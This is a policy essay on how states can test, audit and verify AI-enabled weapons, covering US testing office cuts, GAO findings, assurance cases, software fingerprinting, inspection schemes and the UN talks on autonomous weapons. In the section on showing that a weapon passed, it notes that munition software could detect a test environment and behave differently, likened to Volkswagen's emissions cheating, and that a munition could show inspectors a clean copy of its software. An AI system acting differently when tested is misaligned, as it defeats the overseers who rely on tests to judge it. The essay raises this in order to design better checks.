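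Shereshevsky worries about the extra strikes that AI makes possible, even if each one is lawful. In his example, human analysts find 100 targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. The law permits but does not require attacks on military targets, and limited capacity has held armies back. With Yuval Shany, he suggests presuming that an AI-assisted strike is unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such harm only for high-value targets. He concedes that a fixed threshold could encourage defenders to hide among civilians, and that nobody knows whether armies without these systems would cause less destruction.

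The time-pressure objection is strongest for defence against an incoming missile, when the crew has only seconds to act. In that case the crew has to take precautions before the engagement, by setting limits on area, duration and target type. The objection is weaker for a planned strike on a building, because waiting an hour will usually not lose the target.

Much of the time pressure in planned attacks comes from the attacker's own choices. Article 57 does not state whether an army may count time pressure it created itself, but a reading that let a force skip checks because it had selected more targets would be a poor one. Checking 1,000 targets for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or about 31 people working one eight-hour shift each. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more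 than 2,000. An army that saves that many staff can assign 31 people to check its targets.

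## How a state can check its own forces

Even staff who check a thousand targets carefully can be misled if nobody ran the tests behind the weapon's stated error rates. The people who build a weapon know which tests took place, but they are under pressure to deliver on time. A state therefore needs people outside the programme who can find out what happened and, if necessary, keep the weapon from the troops. The table shows the main ways to do this and describes US powers.

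| Means | What it can reveal | Power to stop fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Independent operational testers | How a production-like weapon performs in realistic trials | Can hold up full production of the largest programmes; no general veto |
| Assurance case | The whole argument for using the weapon, including its gaps | None by itself; an official can refuse a weak case |
| Preserved test records | Which tests ran, on which software version, with what results | None |
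| Inspector general | Almost any file in the department, usually after the event | None; recommends changes |
| Congress | What the law makes the department report, and what hearings bring out | Can withhold money or ban a weapon by law |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Patterns across many programmes | None; recommends changes |

### Independent testers and the cuts of 2025

Each US military service has a test agency that does not answer to the programme manager, although it belongs to the service that wants the weapon. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, sits above these agencies. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress and has a legal right to the department's test data.

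In the largest programmes, operational tests cannot begin until the director approves the plan in writing. Full-rate production must then wait for the director's report on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon effective, but the report does not have to be favourable. The law also lets the department field a weapon before full-rate production, as long as the director sends a report to Congress. Many small drone programmes cost too little for these rules to apply automatically.

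According to GAO, Hegseth told the office in May 2025 to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not legally required. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. This civilian cut was deeper than the halving of staff that Kane and Chaudhry describe. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, gives a later figure of 45 posts.

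The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. Scanlon adds that the office covers only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts. The fast track suits drones and software, so many AI weapons are probably among the 95 or so that it does not cover.

GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some staff said they now oversee programmes outside their field, and gaps in expertise emerged in electronic warfare and other subjects. The electronic warfare gap is serious for AI weapons, because an enemy is likely to jam their links and feed their sensors false signals. GAO identified a risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not attribute any particular failure to the cuts.

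The office also lost senior civilians who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) that quotes GAO. A junior analyst will find it harder to tell a general that a test was inadequate. Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do all the work the law requires, CBS News reported. That work includes an annual report to Congress, which ran to 498 pages for 2024.

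In 2026 the office removed its annual reports from public view, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish them online. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of US weaknesses.

This is a reasonable argument for withholding some details of future tests, but a poor one for removing old reports that foreign governments have had years to copy. The office could move sensitive details to a restricted edition and still publish which weapons it tested and whether the tests were adequate. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that members of Congress see the office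 as an honest broker because its reports balance what the services say about their own programmes. Congress still receives the reports, but outside experts can no longer help its members interpret them.

### Assurance cases and test records

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and lawful for a stated use. It begins with a claim, such as "this loitering munition can search open farmland for armoured vehicles with an acceptable risk to ambulances". That claim rests on smaller ones about the model's error rate, the software that keeps the munition inside its boundary and the operator's ability to call off an attack, each with its own evidence. An outsider can look for gaps without repeating any tests. If all the evidence on ambulances comes from a desert, the case doesn't support a claim about ambulances in snow.

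A long, tidy assurance case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that work on the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with long service was safe. People could make the same assumption about an AI weapon with a good record in one theatre. Whoever decides whether to accept an assurance case should therefore appoint a reviewer to look for reasons to reject it, and give that reviewer the raw test results.

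The raw results can be checked only if the programme has kept them. A useful file contains the test plan, the exact software version, the conditions of each trial, every result and the reasons for any exclusions. Without the original plan, a programme could run 400 trials, decide afterwards that 20 failures were "invalid" and report no failures.

A programme can make changes to its test plan or software visible by computing a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Before testing starts, the programme gives these fingerprints to an office outside its control. An investigator can later recompute them to check whether the files still match. A match proves that nobody has changed the files since the fingerprints were first computed, but not that the tests were good.

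Records also help the next programme. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that Defense Department policy does not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including lessons about testing terms. A programme may therefore sign a contract that gives testers no access to the training data, a year after another programme discovered the same problem in its own contract.

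The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the ministry's work on governance, risk management, training and accountability for AI. It is a general self-assessment, so outsiders can use it to see how the ministry has organised its checks, but it is weak evidence that a particular weapon went through them.

### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general investigates a government department from within. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand almost any of the department's records, including secret ones. The defense secretary may block an inquiry into some sensitive military or intelligence matters but must tell Congress why. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed several in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

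One strength of this system is that the inspector general follows up on its reports. In the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, a recommendation counts as "resolved" once managers agree to act or propose a remedy, and "closed" only after the inspector general has verified the correction. Of two recommendations to the head of the AI office, one was closed and the other was only resolved. The same distinction would be useful for faults in weapons, because a promise to retrain a model doesn't help troops still using the old version.

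Congress is the only outside body that can stop a weapon outright, by refusing to pay for it or by changing the law, but it has to know about the weapon first. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to notify Congress when it waives senior review under Directive 3000.09. The notice does not block the waiver or replace the missing evidence. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act calls for regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would add incident reports and details of safety tests.

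The public learns much less, because the Pentagon does not disclose which weapons have passed senior review, which have failed or how often officials have waived the review. As with legal reviews, it could publish yearly totals without naming any weapon. If the totals showed 12 approvals, no refusals and nine waivers, outsiders could not judge any single decision, but they could reasonably ask whether waivers had become routine.

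Even members of Congress often can't be sure of getting the information they ask for. On 21 September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were concerned AI adoption was taking priority over effective governance, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department does not have to answer a letter from the minority party, but Congress can require it by statute to report and withhold part of a budget until the report arrives.

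### GAO's review of October 2026

Congress relies on GAO to examine programmes in more detail than its members can. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Defense Department applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy while adopting them faster.

The approach comes from a May 2021 memorandum by the Deputy Secretary of Defense, which set out six tenets covering governance, the trust of troops who use AI, the development and purchase of AI, the validation of requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. In 2022 the department turned these tenets into 64 lines of work. Military Times reports that 29 of them were still incomplete in April 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report republished by KJZZ that the memorandum is "not a department instruction", although the department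 has signalled that its staff should follow it.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance data and supporting tactical decisions, so not all were weapons.

- Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said that its requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
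- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment.

The first result is the least worrying, because finding risks is part of an official's job. The four officials who had found none may have simple, harmless projects, or they may not have looked hard enough. The second result is more serious, because a programme's requirements determine what testers measure and what the contractor has to deliver, and anything left out of them is hard to add later. The third result suggests that nobody had yet settled who would monitor the three projects or what data the monitors would need, though the projects may still be monitored.

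The survey is too small to show how common these problems are. GAO looked at ten of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026, fewer than 3 per cent. Even if the ten had been a random sample, three uncertain answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO chose the cases and warned that they do not represent the whole department. The answers also date from June to August 2025, and Czyz told NPR that some projects were still at an early stage, so their officials may have settled the monitoring plans since. The survey does show that such gaps existed in projects that the department knew GAO was examining.

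GAO's findings about the oversight staff do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division, which helps the services apply the tenets, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials said it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The head of the AI office that contains the division reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. A working council on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said they had problems in that period that more collaboration could have eased.

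More staff would not necessarily improve tests. GAO notes that the AI office issues guidance and the services carry it out, so even a fully staffed division could not order a service to repeat a trial. It could, however, notice that three projects had no monitoring plans and help write them.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the shortage of staff. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. As of September 2025, the department had also given GAO no update on earlier recommendations about its AI workforce, which remained open. In the October report, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on such recommendations. In March 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, reminded agencies that GAO's views are "not binding" (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian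 workforce, watchdog finds*). GAO cannot enforce its recommendations, so its influence depends on Congress, which can turn them into legal duties.

### The case for faster approval

Every check takes time, and troops may die while they wait for a weapon. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Slow approvals may not have caused those deaths, but the deaths show what can happen when a base lacks a working defence. Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons is the strongest official statement of the argument that delay endangers troops. It mainly concerns bases and other sites in the United States, and many of the systems it covers are jammers or sensors rather than AI weapons. But its methods could easily spread to AI weapons in general.

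Part of the argument is that officials may have to answer for an accident if they approve a faulty interceptor, but seldom get blamed for delaying a good one when a drone hits the base. The memorandum is meant to correct this imbalance. It requires reviewers to treat delays as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that each approval step gets a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for appeals, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an office has not replied within 30 days, the requester must inform the Secretary's front office.

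There is good evidence that some of the delay serves no purpose. The DoD Inspector General (2026) identified more than 20 department documents on the use of counter-drone systems within the United States and its territories, and some of them contradict one another. A base commander who has to reconcile them learns nothing about how well an interceptor works.

A state can judge whether a shortcut removes duplication or evidence by asking whether the approving official will know less about the version of the weapon under review in the surroundings where it will be used. Merging 20 contradictory documents would remove duplication. Naming an owner and setting a deadline remove neither, as long as a missed deadline does not count as approval.

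If the software, settings and surroundings all match, reusing another service's approval removes only duplicate work. The memorandum sets a looser condition, telling approvers to use existing documents for commanders who face the "same threat". The Pentagon's counter-drone task force will keep a shared repository of technical data and hazard assessments, which should help officials notice where the surroundings differ. The task force also adopted standard testing guidelines in March 2026, which should make results from different services easier to compare.

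The ten-day target for legal reviews runs from when the lawyers have received the information they need. If the lawyers decide what they need, they can insist on error rates and still meet the target, but if the programme decides, it could start the ten days by handing over only a brochure. A fixed list of the test results that every request must include would make this less likely.

Interim approvals allow a weapon to be used before all its tests are finished. The memorandum permits them only when the testing already done indicates low or manageable risk. They make sense for a base under attack, especially if commanders limit where the weapon may fire. But a temporary approval can become permanent if the weapon seems to work and nobody finishes the remaining tests. An expiry date that only new test results can extend would prevent this.

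Written refusals give auditors and commanders a useful record, but the published accounts mention no matching duty to explain an approval. Vincent reports that, in the corrected copy of 5 November, Hegseth also instructed officials to log any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Officials therefore have a delay recorded against them if they ask for one more trial, but may leave no record if they approve on weak evidence. The simplest remedy is to require a signature in both cases, with the approving official listing the tests they relied on and the known gaps.

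The corrected copy also dropped a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with one of the department's lawyers. According to a footnote, the changes remove references to that lawyer's post, so the deletion may be only editorial. But the passage no longer mentions a fielding review, and officials should make clear that any review required elsewhere still applies.

A state can speed up approval without reducing testing. GAO's 2025 review of weapons testing called for involving testers earlier and drew on the practices of leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO concluded that wider use of those practices could make weapons purchases faster. The comparison isn't perfect, because companies do not have an enemy trying to defeat their products, but it weakens the claim that testing itself is the main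 obstacle to faster approval.

### From a vague duty to a checkable one

Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, told a 2025 hearing on military AI that the department often suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". A rule that requires a programme to "test rigorously" has this fault because it does not name a tester or define a pass. An inspector who finds few test records therefore cannot show that anyone broke the rule. The table rewrites the duty for the loitering munition. The figures are examples and do not come from any existing rule.

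| Element | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | The service's operational test agency shall test every new software version of the munition before any unit receives it for combat. |
| Threshold | For each combination of terrain and weather in the request for approval, the version shall complete 299 independent trials with ambulances present and select none of them as a target. |
| Record | Before the first trial, the agency shall lodge the test plan and the software's digital fingerprint with the director of operational testing. It shall add the result of every trial, including those it excludes. |
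| Deadline | The agency shall send a signed report to the director and the approving official within ten days of the last trial. |
| Consequence | The office that distributes the software shall not release a version without a signed report that it passed. Units shall not use it in any combination that it did not pass. |

The threshold requires an error rate for ambulances below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, in each combination of conditions. To test two combinations, the agency would need 598 trials using munitions without warheads, which would take about 30 days at 20 flights a day. That may be practical for a new weapon but not for a weekly update. For minor retraining, the rule could let the agency compare the old and new versions on recorded data and fly fewer trials. A separate clause would have to cover the red team's findings.

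By default, the software goes no further until the test report arrives, so nobody has to discover a breach and persuade a general to withdraw the munition. This also gives the programme a reason to book its testers early.

An inspector general could check compliance without expertise in machine learning. Inspectors would take 59 munitions at random from units, read the software version in each and compare its fingerprint with the one in the test file. If all 59 matched, the inspectors could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of the stock carried unapproved software. They could then compare the dates of the signed reports with the dates of release.

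A determined programme could still weaken the rule by asking the agency to place the ambulances where the munition can easily detect the red cross, or by defining farmland so broadly that it includes villages. The director should therefore approve the plan before the first trial, and needs enough staff to read it.

The rule also needs an emergency exception, because a rigid one could keep a useful weapon from troops who have nothing better. The Deputy Secretary alone could be allowed to waive the threshold, in writing, for one theatre and for no more than 60 days. The waiver would list the missing trials and go to Congress within a week. To renew it, the programme would have to supply results from trials completed in the meantime, so that testing continued even if a weapon was used early.

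## How states could check one another

A national inspector general can compare the software in 59 munitions with a test file because the army has to give the inspector access, but no foreign inspector has that right over AI weapons. A government that wants to know whether a rival tests its weapons has to rely on its own intelligence and what the rival publishes.

Limits on AI weapons would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, and a missile does not become a different weapon between inspections. The airframe of a loitering munition shows very little about how it chooses targets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that if a semi-autonomous weapon can already find, track and prioritise targets by itself, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a switch in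 the software. A remotely controlled vehicle with advanced sensors and computers might need only new software to gain those abilities. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a ban on such weapons, but they thought it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option.

They were more hopeful about large programmes, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive trials that a state would struggle to hide. That argument is weaker now because developers can run many trials in simulation and need only a field to test a small drone.

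Openness is also riskier for AI weapons than for missiles. Test results for an AI weapon reveal its weaknesses to a rival, whereas knowing how many missiles a country owns does not help a rival shoot them down.

A state might want to check three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a rival has a testing process, that a particular weapon passed its tests, and that the weapons in service carry the version that passed.

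### Showing that a testing process exists

Published procedures are the easiest evidence to obtain. Foreign officials can read Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936, see who has to test what, and ask about the gaps, but they cannot tell from the text whether anyone follows it. Domestic audits help with this, and foreign readers probably learned more about American practice from GAO's October 2026 review than from the directive. A country without independent auditors offers no such evidence, so an exchange of documents between an open state and a closed one will reveal more about the open one.

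*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* contains a useful list of what states could publish. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists American, Indian, European and Chinese experts as its authors. They finished it that December after nearly two years of "track 2" talks, which bring together academics and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The 22 practices are therefore not binding, but they show that Chinese and American experts could accept the same wording on red teams and monitoring after deployment.

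*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* proposes that states publish their standards for documentation and legal review, and their criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be and how serious an accident is. Publishing these does not expose a weakness in any particular weapon. The paper also asks governments to consider which practices could go into a legally or politically binding agreement and how to enforce it, but leaves both questions open.

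Two states could learn more about each other's testing if their testers each examined the same civilian image-recognition model, then compared the faults they found. If one team missed most of the faults, that would show that its country's testing process is weak, whatever its manuals require. Neither state would reveal anything about its own weapons.

### Showing that a weapon passed

A state could prove that a weapon passed its tests by inviting foreign observers to the range to watch it fly over mock ambulances and count its mistakes. But the observers would also see which conditions the owner avoided, and a rival's observers would report every failure home. Allies are more likely to accept such visits because they may have to fight beside the weapon. Between rivals, a neutral body could watch the trials and report only whether the weapon met an agreed standard.

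Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing the warheads' design. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container. A computer behind an "information barrier" then compared the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and showed the inspectors only a green or a red light. The three parties developed the technique but never put it into routine use.

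A similar device for AI weapons would be a sealed computer that runs the munition's software on recorded scenes and shows a green light if the model selects fewer than an agreed number of ambulances as targets. Both sides would have to trust the device, since the owner would fear a leak and the inspectors would fear a rigged result. The two sides could build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

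Choosing the test inputs is harder for AI weapons than it was for plutonium checks. If the weapon's owner supplies the scenes, it can pick easy ones. If a rival supplies them, it can learn too much even from a single pass-or-fail light. For example, it could submit 20 batches of scenes, each with a different camouflage netting, and learn which nettings fool the munition. A neutral body should mix the scenes and release one result for the whole set.

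Software, unlike plutonium, can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. A munition's software could likewise detect that it is running on a test computer. Live trials in places chosen at short notice would make this kind of cheating harder.

A newer cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, would let the owner prove mathematically that a particular model reached a certain score on a set of images, without handing over the model. Researchers have built such proofs for machine-learning models, but proofs for large models take a great deal of computing. They also cover only the model's answers to recorded data, so they provide no evidence about sensors, operators or jamming.

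### Lodging and comparing a software fingerprint

A weapon's good result matters little if the troops have other software. The digital fingerprints that a state can use to check its own test files could also work between states, with some additions:

1. The parties agree on which files count. The list has to include the model, the ordinary code and the settings, because an owner who lowers the confidence score needed for an attack changes the weapon without touching the model.
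2. The owner adds a long secret random number to the files and computes the fingerprint of the whole package. Without the random number, a rival that captured a munition could fingerprint its software and learn whether it was the registered version.
3. Before the tests, the owner lodges the fingerprint with a neutral repository, which records the time. The repository never receives the software.
4. At the range, witnesses check that the munitions under test match the lodged fingerprint.
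5. Later, inspectors choose munitions at random from the stock. A device that both sides trust reads the software, takes the random number from the owner, repeats the calculation and shows only "match" or "no match".

The mathematics is the strongest part of the scheme. A common method, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The main risk is that an owner prepares two packages with the same fingerprint, one to test and one to use. With the best general method, this would take about 2^128 attempts, or more than ten trillion years on a machine making a billion billion attempts a second. Older methods are unsafe. Researchers produced two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint in 2004, and two with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017. An agreement therefore has to name the method and allow the parties to replace it.

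A match proves that the device read the same files the owner deposited. It does not prove that the munition runs those files in flight, because the munition could store a clean copy for inspectors and run a different one. A secure chip that records what the munition loads at startup would help, but the owner builds the munition and could tamper with the chip.

A match also cannot rule out a later change of software. An army could keep untested software on a server and install it on the first day of a war. It could also leave some munitions out of the declared stock, or install the untested software in only a few of the declared ones. If 1 per cent of the stock carried different software, a random check of 59 munitions would miss it about 55 per cent of the time. Inspectors would need to check 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

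Even a legitimate update that changes a single number in the model produces a completely different fingerprint, so comparing fingerprints cannot distinguish a small correction from a new weapon. Every update needs a new entry in the repository, which would reveal how often the owner changes its software. Drones that learn after each mission would not match their entries.

### Sealing the record of an attack

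Gubrud and Altmann instead proposed using fingerprints to seal the record of each attack, so that a state could later prove that a person had chosen the target. Their scheme would apply to remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, which their treaty would still allow.

When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves the data from just before the order. This could include what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. A device called a "glass box", because its hardware and software are open to examination, computes a digital fingerprint of the record and adds the time. A treaty organisation collects the fingerprints during regular inspections. Anyone who stole its database would find only meaningless strings of characters.

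A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires and receives the fingerprint from the control station. If the order's time stamp comes before the shot, the order could have caused it. If an attack later looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the fingerprint.

Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, together with inspections and national intelligence, would deter states from cheating. This was easier to believe in 2013, when there were fairly few armed drones. Their scheme requires states to register every remotely operated weapon, and Ukraine now uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Putting glass boxes only on control stations would be cheaper, but they would not record an attack by a drone that doesn't contact its station. The clocks also have to agree closely, or a lawful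 shot could appear to come before the order to fire.

The scheme could nevertheless help with the third claim if each sealed record included the fingerprint of the weapon's software. Suppose a munition hits an ambulance and the owner says the munition was running the tested version. Investigators could compare the fingerprint in the record with the one in the repository. For an autonomous munition, the record could show who launched it and what limits they set, but not that a person chose the ambulance. The monitoring records that armies need anyway would supply most of the data.

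A state can still refuse to produce a record or claim to have lost it in the fighting. An agreement should settle in advance what happens if a state refuses. The organisation would at least know from the stored fingerprint that the record had existed.

### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

No government has agreed to anything like these inspections. The United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Russia and China had not. The declaration calls for rigorous testing of military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. Under the declaration, states should use processes such as monitoring to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning. They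 should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

These are sensible commitments, and they cover software that is not part of a weapon. But they are not legally binding, and the declaration gives no state the right to see another's test results.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have produced similar texts, and support among the largest military powers has shrunk even though the texts require little. About 60 countries, not including China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed the final document, and that neither the United States nor China did.

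The Seoul summit also held a panel on testing. Its report, *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, 2024), treats communicating test results to users and decision-makers as key to decisions about risk.

### Testing language in the UN talks

The main talks on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and several other weapons. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. According to the United Nations (2025), the CCW's expert group is to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding.

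The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), says that states "should" test these weapons, including by realistic simulation of their use, and train the people who command and operate them. It says they should also review the legality of new weapons, as Article 36 already requires of its parties, and review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft encourages states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

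The draft uses "must" for one related duty, which is to have effective internal ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict. It doesn't mention red teams or provide for inspections or other checks by one state on another. It covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, which excludes most decision-support systems.

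The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the text until the last days. He said he deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript of 3 September). Austria's delegate regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. If the rules cover only use, foreign inspectors have no basis for visiting a factory to verify compliance.

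The chair also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" because he found them ambiguous. "Substantially" is ambiguous in Directive 3000.09 too, and "material" does little to clarify which retraining counts. He cut another paragraph to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. If governments object to shared wording about their internal affairs, they are unlikely to accept foreign inspectors soon.

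Some of the testing language grew stronger after the December draft, which does not require reliability, predictability or traceability. In September, one delegation told the United Nations meeting that it valued the provisions on all three. Traceability would be the most useful of them for verification, because investigators need records to compare.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) describes this as an agreement among all 128 parties on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. But the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's delegate complaining that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

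### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules. That effort failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference president, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

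*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) explains that the expert group can now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes further than listing elements, but it commits no state to a treaty. Procedural disputes also stopped the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention, so the same forum will find it very hard to agree on inspections for new rules.

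### A treaty or national rules

Most states want a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Austria argues that without common rules, differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

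The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow the group's definition of these weapons, since every later provision depends on it. A ban on unpredictable weapons would make testing much more important between states, because a government accused of breaking the ban would need test evidence to defend itself.

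The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures at the conference, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to AI weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. The US government has argued that automated target identification can reduce harm to civilians. Türkiye told the United Nations group that its text sets no new legal standards and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

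Britain and China took less definite positions before the conference. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support that kept the work within the CCW. China wanted one that all sides could accept.

A treaty would not by itself reveal what software a munition carries, as supporters of national rules rightly say. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states have generally respected the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither has a verification system. But armies gave up little when they accepted those bans, and many now expect a large advantage from autonomous weapons. A government that fears its rival will cheat has a stronger reason to cheat first, so a treaty on these weapons would need better checks than the older bans have.

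States can try out such checks before they settle the treaty question. Two allies that buy the same munition could lodge its fingerprints with each other, witness each other's trials and inspect a sample of the stock. They would have less to hide from each other than rivals would, and would soon learn whether the devices work in the field and how much information leaks.
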